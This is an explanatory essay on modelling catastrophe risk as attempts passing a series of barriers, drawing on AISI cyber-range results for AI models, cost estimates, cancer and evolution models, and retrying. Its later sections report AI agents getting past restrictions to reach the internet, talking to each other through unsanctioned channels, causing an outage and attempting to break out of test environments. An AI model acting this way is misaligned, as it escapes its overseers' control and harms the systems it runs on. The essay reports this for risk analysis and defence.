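On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had worked on it for five months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, had no planted route for the model to find.

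AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

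The result is a jump in the success rate for a whole chain of steps. The growth rule makes such a jump less surprising, because moderate gains at each of many steps can raise the overall rate from near 0% to near 100%. But a small number of runs can't measure the rate precisely at either end of the jump. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still complete all of its twelve runs about 5% of the time. At the low end, AISI cautioned, according to Infobae, that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. A record of no successes is therefore compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate a thousand attempts would bring λ to 1.

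The test left out several barriers that a real attacker would meet. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders or team responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials or internet connection. Help Net Security also reports that one built-in Windows protection was off, the systems lacked recent security updates, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Each of these gaps makes the success rate higher than it would be against a well-run company.

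But the test may also understate the risk. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, larger budgets or a human directing the model could all improve the results. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, notes in Infosecurity Magazine that many real networks may also have weaker defences than the simulated one. He warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

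In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's list of barriers that a real attack would still face beyond such a test. An attacker would have to get around the provider's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or act faster than any team watching it. AISI considers these barriers important, but Mathur doubts that they would do much to stop an attack.

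In the reference case, suppose three of the six barriers are technical and a new model passes them almost every time, while the other three, the ones on AISI's list, keep their pass probability of 0.1. The per-attempt success probability then rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts instead of 693,000. If Mathur is right and the remaining barriers each stop only half the attempts, it takes about five. Nobody has measured those three barriers, so the test cannot show which figure is closer. Breaking into one company's network is also far from causing a catastrophe, which would probably involve barriers that no network simulation includes.

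### What an attempt costs

The number of people who use AI, or of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) running at once, gives at most an upper limit on N. Almost none of those users or agents will ever make an attempt, and the share that will is much harder to estimate than the total.

Cost sets a second upper limit on the number of attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, $1 million buys about 6,000 attempts of the Zero Energy kind. At GPT-6 Astra's $429, it buys about 2,300. The newer model allows roughly 2.6 times as many attempts for the same money, which raises λ as much as a 17% rise in p would with six barriers. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These prices cover only the model's computing, so a criminal who also has to buy equipment, hide their identity or launder money would pay more per attempt.

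Dividing the cost of an attempt by q gives the average spending per success. If each attempt costs $168 and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the average is $168 million. Halving the price of an attempt lowers this to $84 million, while doubling p at all six barriers lowers it to about $2.6 million. An attacker with limited money therefore gains more from a better model than from a cheaper one, unless the price falls enormously.

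An attacker can also spend money on improving each attempt instead of making more attempts. AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its earlier simulations, it allowed the model 100 million tokens per run. AISI reported that performance kept improving up to that limit, and expected it to improve further with more tokens. On a fixed budget, spending twice as much on each attempt halves N, so it helps the attacker only if it more than doubles q. With six barriers, that takes a rise of just over 12% in each pass probability, the same figure as in the growth rule.

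This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure q in advance. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, listed on its blog, concludes that raising compute limits changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A tester who stops each run early will underestimate q for an attacker who would keep going.

Releasing a model's files for anyone to download (making it an *open-weight* model) can change all three inputs at once. More people can use the model, so N may rise. The provider can no longer refuse requests or close accounts, so k falls. If the model is more capable than earlier open-weight ones, p rises. In the reference case, losing one barrier and doubling the attempts would raise λ from 1 to 20 even if p did not change.

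The delay before this happens is short. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps, such as the one it saw with Claude Mythos Preview. Haigh is less cautious and expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027.

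### How far each input has moved

Sensitivity measures how much λ would change if an input changed, which is different from how much the input has changed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the second. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies, and calculate the expected yearly loss from each as the product of four factors:

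expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The first two factors multiply to N, and the third is q. Murray and colleagues get the probability of success by breaking each attack into steps and multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities, as in the example of the guard and the lock.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. The scenarios required thousands of estimates, too many to ask of human experts, so for the other eight they used a language model to simulate five experts with different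 backgrounds.

With the best AI systems available at the time of the study, the models gave a higher expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected loss fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave.

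To find out which factor was responsible for a change, Murray and colleagues compared the factors on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts per attacker by 20%, triples the probability of success and raises the damage by half. The expected loss then grows 10.8-fold. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total:

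| Factor | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Probability of success | 3 | 1.10 | 46% |
| Damage per success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |

These numbers are invented. In the actual results, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that mattered most in one scenario was often unimportant in another, and sometimes pushed the risk down. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver in any scenario. The simulated experts attributed this to the greater risk of being caught with more attempts and to attackers' lack of infrastructure to make them. Cheaper AI runs would not directly remove either obstacle.

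This is compatible with the rule that p matters k times as much as N. A factor's share of the change depends on how strongly it affects the result and how much it has changed. All four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula affect the result equally strongly, because each enters once. The probability of success is already the product of all the steps, so it includes the effect of k. If AI made each of six steps 10% more likely to succeed, the probability of success would rise by 77%, which would count as much as a 77% rise in the number of attackers. A factor's share can also be small because attackers have not yet changed their behaviour, in which case it could grow later.

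The shares themselves may not be reliable. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and simulated experts supplied most of the estimates. In the one scenario where humans also gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Six step probabilities that are all 6% too low make the product 31% too low, so in this comparison the errors in the counts mattered more than the errors in the probabilities, the reverse of what one would expect from the formula alone. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, although this may be partly because probabilities, unlike counts, cannot exceed 1.

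The estimates are also old by the standards of the field. The study assumes the best AI systems of October 2025, when the leading results on its two benchmarks were 55% and 12.5% of tasks completed. The Zero Energy results came about a year later. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI thought the length of cyber task that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. Haigh advises treating any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include this study. The method is more durable than the numbers, since anyone can put new estimates into the same four factors. It would also need more factors, because Murray and colleagues left out both the AI companies' safeguards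 and any improvement in defences.

### Newcomers

AI may not raise N and q together. In its assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC considers it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools will give a wider range of state and non-state groups the ability to break into networks. The groups that gain this ability through AI are presumably less skilled, on average, than those that already had it.

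Suppose a second million attempts join the reference case, made by people whose pass probability is 0.05 at each barrier instead of 0.1. The number of attempts doubles, but each newcomer's q is 64 times smaller, so λ rises only from 1 to 1.016 and P from 63.2% to 63.8%. An analyst who multiplied the new N by the old q, overlooking that the average q had almost halved, would get λ = 2 and a probability of 86%. If the same AI model also raised the existing attackers' pass probabilities by 12%, from 0.1 to 0.112, the probability would actually reach about 86%, and almost all of the increase would come from those skilled attackers.

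Murray and colleagues' data-breach scenario is a milder example of this pattern. It had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, but the AI systems of late 2025 did not increase the probability of success. For a crime that pays off in small amounts, the extra attacks still add to total losses. Extra attempts add much less to the risk of a catastrophe with one very hard barrier, because people with no chance of passing that barrier add nothing to λ, however many of them try.

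## Barriers of unequal strength

In the reference case all six barriers are equally strong, which real barriers almost never are. A night guard may stop half of all burglars, while the vault door behind him stops all but one in a hundred. The per-attempt success probability is still the product of the pass probabilities, whatever their sizes:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Three barriers with a pass probability of 0.01 each and three that stop nobody give q = 0.01³ × 1³, or one in a million, the same as six barriers at 0.1. The order of the barriers does not affect q.

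### Averages that mislead

To replace unequal barriers with equal ones, an analyst has to use the *geometric mean*, the k-th root of the product of the k pass probabilities. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean gives the wrong answer, as these sets of six barriers against a million attempts show:

| Pass probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | λ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
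| Three at 0.01, three at 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
| Three at 0.15, three at 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Three at 0.19, three at 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.0069 | 0.7% |

For a fixed arithmetic mean of the failure probabilities, equal barriers are the worst case for the defender. Two barriers at 0.1 let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attempts. If one weakens to 0.15 and the other strengthens to 0.05, they let through 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%. In general (a + d)(a − d) = a² − d², so any difference between two barriers lowers the product of their failure probabilities. An analyst who knows only the arithmetic mean and treats the barriers as equal therefore gets the highest q that fits it. This overestimates the risk, which is the safer direction, but in the last row it makes λ almost 150 times too high.

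Pooling the records of all the barriers is riskier, because the error can go either way. Suppose a defender divides the total number of passes by the total number of checks. If a million attempts face a barrier with a pass probability of 0.01 followed by five at 0.5, there would be about 1,019,000 checks and 19,700 passes, a pooled rate of 1.9%. Six equal barriers at 1.9% would give a λ of 0.00005, but the true λ is over 300. If the strong barrier came last instead, the true λ would be the same, but the pooled rate would be 49%, which implies a λ of about 14,000.

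### Which barrier to strengthen

Halving any one barrier's pass probability halves q. Lowering a weak barrier's pass probability from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore reduces q by the same factor as lowering a strong barrier's from 0.01 to 0.005.

A fixed absolute reduction in pass probability lowers q most at the strongest barrier, because q changes by the same percentage as the barrier's own p. Cutting 0.005 from a pass probability of 0.5 lowers q by 1%, while cutting 0.005 from 0.01 lowers it by 50%. Losing the strongest barrier also raises λ the most. If the barrier at 0.01 disappears, λ rises a hundredfold, whereas losing the barrier at 0.5 only doubles it. A defender with limited time for maintenance should therefore look after the strongest barrier first.

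It makes sense to spend money first on the barrier whose failure probability costs least to halve, which will often be a weak barrier rather than the strongest one. Halving a failure probability of 0.5 means stopping one more attempt in every four that arrive. Halving 0.01 means stopping half of the attempts that get past a barrier that already stops 99%, and those attempts are probably unusual and hard to catch. Costs should be compared again after each halving, since the next one at the same barrier will probably cost more.

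### When the weakest link matters

An attempt that must pass six barriers in series succeeds only if it breaks all of them. The proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link therefore does not apply, because it is about a chain holding up a load, which fails if any one link breaks.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. If the city has a single wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point, which is the *weakest-link* case. If it has several walls, only the highest matters, which is the *best-shot* case. Varian takes these cases, and a third in which everyone's effort adds up, from a 1983 analysis by Jack Hirshleifer.

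The uneven wall represents a danger with several routes when attackers can see which is easiest. Raising the wall helps only at its lowest part, and only until another part becomes the lowest. Several walls in a row represent barriers in series. If the barriers are independent, every wall matters, because each stops some of the people who got over the others. Only the highest would matter if everyone able to climb it could also climb the rest.

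In the reference case, suppose that 1% of attempts find a route with only three barriers, each with a pass probability of 0.1. Those 10,000 attempts have a one-in-a-thousand chance each and contribute 10 to λ. The other 990,000 contribute 0.99. The short route now accounts for over 90% of the expected successes:

| Situation | λ | P |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt faces six barriers | 1 | 63% |
| 1% of attempts face only three | 11 | 99.998% |
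| The same, with a seventh barrier on the long route | 10.1 | 99.996% |
| The same, with a fourth barrier on the short route instead | 2.0 | 86% |
| Every attempt uses the three-barrier route | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Adding a barrier that one attempt in ten gets past to the long route alone would barely change the risk. Even if only one attempt in a thousand used the short route, that route would contribute as much to λ as all the other attempts together. Halving the pass probability of a barrier shared by both routes halves λ, while doing the same to a barrier found only on the long route would lower λ by less than 5%.

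Varian models how much effort people put into making a system reliable when each weighs their own benefit from it against the cost of their effort. In the weakest-link case, where reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe everyone is, because nobody gains by making more effort than that person. When people differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, since the highest cost among them is likely to rise. If reliability depends on total effort instead, adding people makes the system more reliable. When several organisations each guard a separate route to the same catastrophe, the one that cares least about preventing it will have the most influence on the overall risk.

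Varian also finds that, in the weakest-link case, making the responsible party pay for every failure, even if it was careful, does not in general produce the best level of effort. A rule that makes the party pay only if it falls short of a set standard of care can produce that level. The model leaves out a good deal, including how a court would know the right standard, but it gives a reason to want common minimum standards where attackers can choose among routes.

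### Barriers that take time

Some barriers delay an attempt without ending it. A person can repeat a difficult laboratory procedure until it works, so success depends on finishing every step before something stops them, such as being arrested or running out of money.

Suppose that each of k steps has a constant chance of being finished per unit of time, with an average duration τ (tau), and that the steps must come in order. If the deadline T is short compared with τ, the chance of finishing all of them in time is about

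q ≈ (T/τ)^k / k!

Here k! (k factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, which is 720 for six steps. The chance that one step finishes within a short time T is about T/τ. If all six steps ran at once and independently, the chance that all finished within T would be about (T/τ)⁶. They could finish in 720 equally likely orders, but the task requires one particular order, so the formula divides by 720.

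If six steps take ten years each on average, one searcher needs 60 years on average. The chance of finishing in three years is about 0.3⁶/720, or one in a million. A million independent searchers would therefore get a first success in about three years. In general, the time to the first success is about

T ≈ τ × (k!/N)^(1/k)

For a billion searchers this gives about one year. A thousand times as many searchers shorten the wait only about threefold, because the wait is inversely proportional to the sixth root of N. With barriers that each attempt either passes or fails, a thousand times as many attempts a year would bring the first success a thousand times sooner. Slow steps are therefore a much better defence against large numbers of searchers, though not against a tool that speeds up every step. Halving all six durations halves the time to the first success, however many searchers there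 are.

The deadline also matters a lot because it affects every step. If the police catch the searchers after 18 months instead of three years, each one's chance of success falls by a factor of about 60.

For steps of different lengths, the product of their average durations replaces τ^k, so two ten-year steps give the same result as one of five years and one of twenty. This holds only while every step is long compared with the deadline. A step that takes a week on average uses up about a week, which lowers the chance of finishing within three years by about 4%. A seventh ten-year step would lower it by a factor of about 23. An analyst can therefore leave the quick steps out of the count. The formula also overestimates the chance as the deadline approaches the length of a step. With a three-year deadline the exact chance is 0.78 in a million, and with a ten-year deadline the formula gives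 more than twice the true figure.

### Cancer as a series of slow steps

The best-known use of this formula is in medicine. If a cell becomes cancerous only after several rare changes, each cell in the body is an attempt and each change is a slow step. The chance that a cell has finished k steps by a given age is proportional to age to the power k. The rate at which cells finish at that age, which doctors see as new cases, is proportional to age to the power k − 1. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the constant in this rate as the number of cells times the rates of all the steps, divided by (k − 1)!.

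In 1953 Nordling reported that cancer deaths among men in four countries rose with about the sixth power of age, and suggested that a cancer cell resulted from seven successive mutations. Under a sixth-power law, the death rate at 70 is 64 times the rate at 35. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) tested the idea separately on 17 types of cancer, using deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 among people aged 25 to 74. For nine of the 17, all cancers of the digestive system, the fitted power was between 4.97 and 6.48, which is consistent with six or seven steps.

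The other eight, including cancers of the lung, breast and prostate, did not follow the law. Armitage and Doll argued that the rate of some step had changed over people's lives, because of hormones or cigarettes, for example. That argument could reconcile the theory with almost any curve, but they were able to test it for lung cancer. Older people belonged to generations that had smoked less, and when Armitage and Doll compared people born in the same period, the shortfall at high ages disappeared.

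In working out the exceptions, they also found that the effect of changing a step depends on where it comes in the sequence. Speeding up the first of seven steps for a few years in childhood raises the cancer rate at 60 appreciably, because the altered cells have decades to go through the rest. Speeding up the same step in middle age does little. Changing the last step affects the cancer rate immediately, because the rate of new cancers at any moment is proportional to how fast that step is happening then. Similarly, when attackers must work through slow steps, obstructing the last step cuts successes at once, while obstructing the first doesn't stop those who have already passed it.

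Armitage and Doll warned that their result did not prove that there are seven steps. Fewer steps would be enough if the rate of one of them rose with age, and diseases such as coronary thrombosis show similar curves although they probably have different causes. Three years later they proposed an alternative that, according to Ashley (1969) in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis*, explained the observed death rates with only two steps.

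Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, studied Americans who had already had cancer in one kidney. New cancers appeared in the other kidney at a constant rate for decades, whatever the patient's age at the first diagnosis. If several steps had remained, the rate should have risen. They conclude that the earlier changes are common in ageing tissue and that the last step limits the rate.

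They reconcile this with the steep rise across the whole population by assuming that people differ in susceptibility and that each person's risk climbs to a plateau. Under these assumptions, models with 7, 10 and 13 steps fitted the rates of pancreatic cancer in women about equally well. A model with up to six groups of people can easily fit 11 age-specific rates, so the good fit is weak evidence for their account. The similar fits are stronger evidence that nobody can infer the number of steps from the slope of such a curve.

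### Hard steps in the history of life

A related argument starts from the date of a single success. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noted that life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, while the Sun can support life for about 10 billion. The two periods have no obvious connection, so he asked why they are so close.

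Carter argued that if intelligent life usually evolved much faster than the Sun burns out, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match would be a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, almost every planet runs out of time, and observers exist only on the rare lucky planets, where they typically arrive well into the available time. With k hard steps, meaning steps that each take much longer on average than the time available, the chance of finishing by time t grows as t^k. Successful planets finish on average k/(k+1) of the way through, which is halfway for one step and two-thirds of the way for two. Carter concluded that there was at least one hard step and probably no more than two.

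*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that climate models now suggest the biosphere, or at least most plant life on land, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun leaves its stable phase. With this earlier deadline, humans arrived 70% to 80% of the way through the available period, which is the average position for two to four hard steps. One planet is weak evidence about the number of steps, however, because even with a single hard step, a quarter of successful planets would succeed in the last quarter of their time.

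*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) shows that when a sequence of hard steps finishes in time, the durations of the steps and the time left over all have similar distributions, even if some steps are much harder than others. Suppose two steps take 10 years and 1,000 years on average, and somebody completes both within one year. On average, each step will have taken about four months, with four months to spare. An observer who studied only the successes could not tell which step was a hundred times harder. For the same reason, the early appearance of life on Earth does not show that life starts easily.

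Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps, though they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They examine five common candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists often call such events improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that earlier or parallel versions may have died out without trace, or that the first success may have taken over the niche and blocked later ones. On their account, each step had to wait until the environment allowed it. Humans, for example, need at least about half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of the planet's history.

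In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that any one of these events may have waited for the right conditions. He objects that the alternative does not explain why the gaps between them are similar in length, or why the time remaining is about as long as a typical gap. He also thinks the absence of visible civilisations elsewhere means something on the way to one must be very unlikely. Mills and colleagues find this absence less puzzling, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible signals.

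The even spacing of the five events is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks. Mills and colleagues estimate that the gaps between the events average about 840 million years, with the longest only two to three times the shortest. The model predicts that the gaps follow the same distribution, but their lengths can still differ widely. Four gaps drawn at random from that distribution would all lie within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, so the spacing is more regular than the model would normally produce. Some of that regularity may come from how people chose the candidates, since some proponents of the model use even spacing to test whether an event qualifies. Other planets could provide better evidence. If Mills and colleagues are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like worlds, whereas hard steps early in the sequence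 would make them rare.

### A test with 32 steps

Tests of AI models on long tasks record how far each run got, which gives some evidence on whether the steps are equally hard. The 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues describe is AISI's The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average.

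If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would correspond to a pass probability of 0.963 per step, and the average run would complete about 18 steps. Many other patterns also multiply to 30%, and they predict different averages:

| Assumption | Average steps completed |
|---|---|
| The first 16 are equally hard, the last 16 always succeed | 14 |
| All 32 are equally hard | 18 |
| The first 16 always succeed, the last 16 are equally hard | 25 |
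| Equally long steps, and only the computing budget stops a run | 28 |
| AISI's result | 22 |

The result hints that the harder steps came late. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with about 12 if all the steps were equally hard. The results for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 also fit this pattern. It averaged 16 steps and finished none of about ten runs, whereas a model with that average would finish about one run in five if the steps were equally hard.

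Another possible explanation relates to the last assumption in the table. Some runs may have ended because they reached AISI's token limit. The steps would then behave more like slow steps with a deadline than like barriers that a run passes or fails. This would also raise the average, even if no late step were harder.

Ten runs are too few to tell whether all steps are equally hard, because if they were, chance alone would still give an average of 22 or more about one time in six. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the higher success rate that Anterola and colleagues give for Mythos Preview comes from a newer version of the model. AISI also counts 3 finished runs for GPT-5.5, one more than Anterola and colleagues do.

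AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, shows how one hard barrier can keep a model from testing the later ones. It simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI pointed out that this failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, the newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Anyone who took the April result as evidence of six or seven strong barriers still to come would have badly overestimated how long they would hold.

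## Retrying, learning and stopping after a failed attempt

The formula P ≈ 1 − e^(−λ) assumes that a failure ends the attempt and changes nothing else. But a burglar who can't open a lock may try again, tell a friend what went wrong, or set off an alarm that brings the police. Retrying can greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe, and learning from failures can raise or lower it. An alarm that stops all further attempts can keep the chance small, no matter how many people would have tried.

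### Sum against product

A six-digit lock behaves like the reference case, because a random guess gets each digit right one time in ten. If the lock gives no sign until all six digits are right, a thief guessing at random needs a million tries on average. If it clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can work on one digit at a time, which takes an average of ten guesses per digit and 60 for the whole code.

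In general, an attempt that can stay at a barrier until it passes needs on average

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_k tries,

while one that has to start again after every failure needs

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) attempts.

Starting again also means repeating the barriers already passed, so the million attempts in the reference case involve about 1.11 million tries at individual barriers.

How the defender divides the protection matters much more when attackers can retry. A single barrier with a pass probability of one in a million gives the same q as six barriers at 0.1, but a thief who can stay and retry needs a million tries on average to pass the single barrier and only 60 to pass all six. The total is never much larger than the number of tries needed for the strongest barrier alone, so several moderate barriers are a poor substitute for a very strong one unless a failure sends the thief back to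 the start.

### Two drugs at once

Doctors encountered this difference when they began to treat tuberculosis with drugs. In a large infection, a few bacteria are resistant to any given drug by chance. Suppose a patient carries 100 million bacteria, and one in a million is resistant to drug A and, independently, one in a million to drug B. Drug A alone leaves about 100 survivors. If they multiply back to 100 million and the doctor then switches to drug B, about 100 bacteria survive again. These are resistant to both drugs, because the bacteria passed the barriers one at a time. If the patient takes both drugs together from the start, only a bacterium already resistant to both can survive, and the chance that the patient carries even one is about 1 in 10,000.

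The British Medical Research Council compared streptomycin alone with streptomycin plus a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), in a trial it reported in the British Medical Journal in 1950. Streptomycin-resistant bacteria appeared in 33 of 49 patients (67%) on streptomycin alone and in 5 of 48 (10%) on both drugs.

The trial compared one drug with two. No group took the drugs in turn, so the trial supports the argument for giving them together but doesn't show how much worse it would be to give them in turn. The fall from 67% to 10% is also far smaller than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. PAS is a fairly weak drug and probably failed to kill many of the bacteria that streptomycin left alive.

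### A limited chance to retry

Most attempts fall between one try and unlimited tries. Let r be the probability that an attempt gets another try after failing at a barrier, and let p′ be the probability that it eventually passes. It passes at once with probability p. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)r, it is back where it was, with the same chance p′ as before:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × r × p′

Solving for p′ gives

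p′ = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

In the reference case, with the same r at all six barriers, the results are:

| Chance of another try (r) | Effective pass probability (p′) | λ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 1.76 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 36 | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 21,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The effective pass probability is p times the average number of tries at the barrier. At r = 0.1 that average is 1.10, so retrying raises λ about as much as making every barrier 10% easier to pass. At r = 0.5 the average is only 1.8 tries, but adding two more barriers of the same kind would not quite bring λ back to 1. If each barrier allows three tries, as many password systems do, λ is 396.

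The formula assumes that every try succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier failures. If instead one robber in ten knows how to open a lock and the other nine never will, extra tries don't help. Retrying is much more dangerous when luck or variation decides the outcome than when the attacker lacks an ability.

AI developers can influence r, because it depends partly on how a model reacts when something blocks it. OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a newer one that could work for long periods "often kept trying". Even if the newer model were no more likely to get past a restriction on any single try, retrying would raise its overall chance of getting past.

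Persistent models also concentrate their attempts where the barriers are hardest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test in July in which agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through channels they were not supposed to have.

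Two tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come close to measuring r. In the first, testers record what a model does after an automated reviewer rejects its proposed action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. In the second, models faced the hardest tasks from the July benchmark in a simulated setting without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the second test after it had seen the July failure, and models may do better in a situation their developer has already studied than in one nobody has foreseen.

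### Learning from failures

A thief who has to start over after each failure can still learn from earlier tries. Suppose a failed guess at the six-digit code reveals which digit was wrong. The thief re-enters the digits already known and guesses the next one, failing nine times per digit on average. The whole code then takes about 55 attempts instead of a million, or 28 if the thief never repeats a wrong digit. Different people could also make these attempts, as long as each tells the next what happened.

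The defender can remove this advantage by hiding where an attempt failed or by changing the code between attempts. Neither is possible at every barrier. In a laboratory procedure, for example, nobody can change the chemistry, and the experimenter can usually see which step went wrong.

Learning is usually more gradual than this. Suppose that after every 100,000 attempts of the reference case, the pass probability at all six barriers rises by 5% because attackers have learned something, or falls by 5% because defenders have made repairs:

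| Who learns | λ over a million attempts | P over a million attempts | P if attempts never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5.2 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Nobody | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| Defenders | 0.36 | 30% | 31% |

The bottom row has a limit because each batch of 100,000 attempts adds only 74% as much to λ as the batch before it. If defenders keep improving at a steady rate, even an endless series of attempts may never succeed. Hutchins and colleagues' claim that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage holds only in cases like this one.

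Defenders learn from a failure only if they notice it and repair the right thing. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents caused an outage in an internal service. Its security team closed a weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI says the agents regained access to the internet, which they were not supposed to reach, on 8 July. The team had removed one way past the barrier, but others remained, so the probability of getting past it had not fallen much.

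Deliberate testing is a better way to learn, because defenders don't have to wait for a real attempt. After another incident in September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it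 had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

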